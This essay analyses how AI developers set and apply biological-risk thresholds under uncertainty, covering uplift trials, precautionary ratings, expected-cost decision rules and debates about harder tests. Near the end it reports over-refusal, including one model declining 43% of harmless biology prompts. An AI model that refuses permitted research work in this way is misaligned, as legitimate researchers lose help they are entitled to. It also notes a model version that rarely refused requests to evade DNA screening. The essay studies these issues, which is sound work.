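| Meaning of the margin | 95% interval for Opus 4 | Chance that Opus 4 exceeds 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4 exceeds 2.8 |
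|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.85 to 7.6 | 43% | 20% |

Under every interpretation of the trial, there is a large chance that Opus 4 was above the acceptable level, so Anthropic's caution was justified. The case for clearing Sonnet 4 is weaker, partly because the trial used an earlier version that Anthropic acknowledged was probably less capable. However, in separate questioning, Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model.

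The upper limit of 5 was of little use in this trial because the control group averaged 25%, which capped the ratio at 4. A fivefold gain would have been possible only if the control group had averaged 20% or less.

The results also depended on how the plans were scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.53 with an updated version of Deloitte's scoring guide, a shift of 0.32 on the log scale and about three times the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 line. People with Opus 4 wrote much better plans, but every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If the plans had been scored only on complete success, as in the laboratory trial, both groups would have scored zero.

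Anthropic knew that written plans were a weak proxy, but to be conservative it applied a threshold similar to its real-world one. It relied on a probabilistic model to convert test results into real-world uplift. Its own laboratory evidence was limited. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so AI had little room to help.

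### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI reached the same position two months later, in July 2025. It had said in June that it expected its coming models to reach its "High" rating for biological risk, meaning that they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (Fortune, 2025). In July, it applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. OpenAI repeated this wording for GPT-5 in August.

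Neither decision seems to have involved a new human trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies from that July, lists one trial, the one on Claude Opus 4. (OpenAI's trial with 100 participants isn't in the table, perhaps because it tested an older model.)

OpenAI was still taking this precaution in mid-2026, when it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, used firmer wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biology, and notes that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly. Better scores therefore can't explain the change of wording.

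OpenAI's September 2026 card for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, shows more clearly what the rating depends on. Three of its High-level tests compare the model with scientists with doctorates. Because the model refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Experts' level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
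| Laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Whether Astra exceeds the experts on the second test depends on how its refusals are counted. It refused 16 of the 60 questions, which accounts for the gap between 63% and 90%. If it had done as well on those as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, so it probably does exceed the experts. But OpenAI thinks this test and the third may be close to saturation and is considering retiring both. None of the three tests measures what a novice can do with the model.

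Independent tests produced similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the newest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. It received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release, so it had no time for a laboratory trial.

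Now that the High rating is settled, OpenAI's newer biology tests mostly address the next level, "Critical", which concerns help for experts developing a new pathogen. GPT-6 Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four current Critical-level tests. These ask the model to predict the outcomes of biological experiments, and OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added a simulation of an automated laboratory, but it has not yet set a threshold for "concerning uplift" in the simulation, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two pandemic scientists tried to get new ideas for biological threats from the model and found it weak at this.

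The evidence behind Anthropic's decisions has also changed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 started from the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This comparison only ranks the two models by capability. It supports giving Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, provided Opus 5 isn't unusually strong in biology for its general ability.

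In cybersecurity, evidence has placed a model above a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By the time it published the GPT-6 Astra card in September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Testers had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and build a working attack within 12 hours. Because a model can attack a test machine by itself, testers can observe the dangerous act almost directly, which they can't do for a novice with a biological weapon.

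### Early-warning margins

A developer can also set an alert level below the dangerous one, so that a model triggers a response before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind has built its safety framework around such early-warning levels, and Anthropic's figure of 2.8, well below 5, served the same purpose for Opus 4.

The margin has to cover measurement error and any growth in uplift before the next test. In the worked calculation, a developer with one fairly precise trial had to act at a corrected ratio of 1.28, or 0.25 on the log scale, to keep the chance of missing a doubling at 5%. If uplift could rise by another 0.4 on that scale before the next test, the alert level falls to −0.15, a ratio of 0.86, so even a model that gave people no help (a ratio of 1) would trigger it.

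If the benchmark's bias had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and tests were frequent enough that uplift rose by only 0.1 between them, the alert could be set at a ratio of 1.5, which would be useful. Anthropic's two figures are 0.58 apart on the log scale. That gap gives the same 5% protection if the total error has a standard deviation of at most 0.35 and uplift doesn't grow in the meantime. Noise in the Opus 4 trial alone was between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on what the trial's margins mean, and that range doesn't account for the difference between a written plan and a real weapon.

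### Weighing the two mistakes

A developer who can't locate the threshold can still decide by comparing the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold h. Let C₁ be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and C₂ the cost of missing a crossing. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and leaving them out has an expected cost of pC₂. Acting is cheaper when

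p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a miss costs nine times as much as needless safeguards, the developer should act once p exceeds 10%.

For example, a bell curve on the log scale fitted to the laboratory trial's pooled interval, 0.74 to 2.62, puts about 13% of the probability above a ratio of 2. (The worked calculation gave 14% because it centred the curve on the published estimate of 1.42, slightly above the interval's midpoint on that scale.) Acting is then the better choice if a miss does more than 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as much harm as needless safeguards. A catastrophic release of a pathogen could easily be that much worse than some wrongly refused questions.

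The threshold of 2 and the normal approximation are both illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the threshold is 2.8, the same interval gives a probability of about 1.5%, and a miss has to be 65 times as bad. That probability comes from the far tail of the bell curve, where the approximation is least reliable.

Anthropic's written-plan trial gives a stronger reason to act. With a 29% to 43% chance that Opus 4 exceeded 2.8, safeguards were worthwhile if a miss would be more than 1.3 to 2.4 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards. For Sonnet 4, the multiple is between 4 and about 200. Releasing the two models under different safeguards is consistent with the rule for many plausible estimates of how much worse a miss would be, although Anthropic did not present its decision this way.

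C₂ should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so leaky filters lower it. C₁ should leave out money already spent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the safeguards before any model required them, which made switching them on cheaper. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. C₁ is lower for a reversible precaution than for a permanent one, but only if the developer keeps gathering evidence that could justify reversing it.

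### Whether developers need harder tests

Righetti argues that most dangerous-capability tests are easy enough that a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may not be dangerous. When models pass, developers introduce a harder test, and the process repeats. Models could eventually match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify costly action. He suggests instead agreeing in advance on a test hard enough to settle whether a model is dangerous.

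Righetti's ideal is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and either AI or the internet to help, and would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the skills. Active Site's trial came fairly close, but it supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. Even the ideal trial would need a threshold, and Righetti leaves open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough.

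A hypothetical example helps show when a harder test is worth having. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Hard | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

If missing a dangerous capability is ten times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the capability is above 9%. On either test, a pass then justifies acting and a fail justifies not acting. If the safeguards are so burdensome that a miss is only twice as bad, the developer should act above 33%, and only a pass on the hard test justifies acting.

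Righetti is therefore right about drastic measures, such as pausing development or permanently withholding a model's weights, which are the kind he has in mind. Filters on a narrow set of biology questions are much less disruptive, and an easy test can justify them. But his argument gets stronger as tests saturate, because once every new model passes the easy test, whether or not it is safe, passing is no longer evidence of danger.

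Waiting for a decisive trial delays action. Active Site's results came out nine months after the release of Opus 4. A developer that did nothing until then would in effect have been assuming that missing a dangerous capability would do little harm.

### Two objections to acting early

One objection is that a threshold is meaningless if a company can act without finding that a model has crossed it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raised the related question of whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. If no test can ever rule out danger, every later model will get the same safeguards, whatever the threshold is. OpenAI's repeated precautionary ratings seem to fit this pattern.

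Anthropic can fairly reply that the threshold still mattered in May 2025, because it determined where the company had to look and what it had to disprove. The same tests led Anthropic to put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under different safeguards and to conclude that neither needed the next level, ASL-4. That reply is weaker in late 2026, when the best models far exceed experts on the older tests. A developer could restore some of the threshold's meaning by stating in advance what probability that a model has crossed it they will tolerate, and what result would lead them to lift the safeguards. Anthropic's figures of 2.8 and 5 were a start, because outsiders could check the trial's result against them.

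The other objection is that filters waste legitimate researchers' time by blocking harmless questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that its filters might do this. OpenAI's tests suggest the problem is small. GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% for GPT-5.5. Those figures count only the model's own refusals, not blocks by the separate filters around it. In SecureBio's tracking, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer 43% of harmless biology prompts even after an improvement. The two sets of prompts differ, so the companies may be closer than these figures imply, but a biologist who faced the 43% rate in daily work would have good reason to complain.

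C₁ should include these harms, and a developer that leaves them out will act too readily. If blocked questions delay a vaccine or a treatment, people could die. But the developer can reduce these harms without first locating the threshold, by narrowing the filters or giving vetted researchers a less restricted model. The second option needs care. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off refused only 2% of requests to help evade DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.
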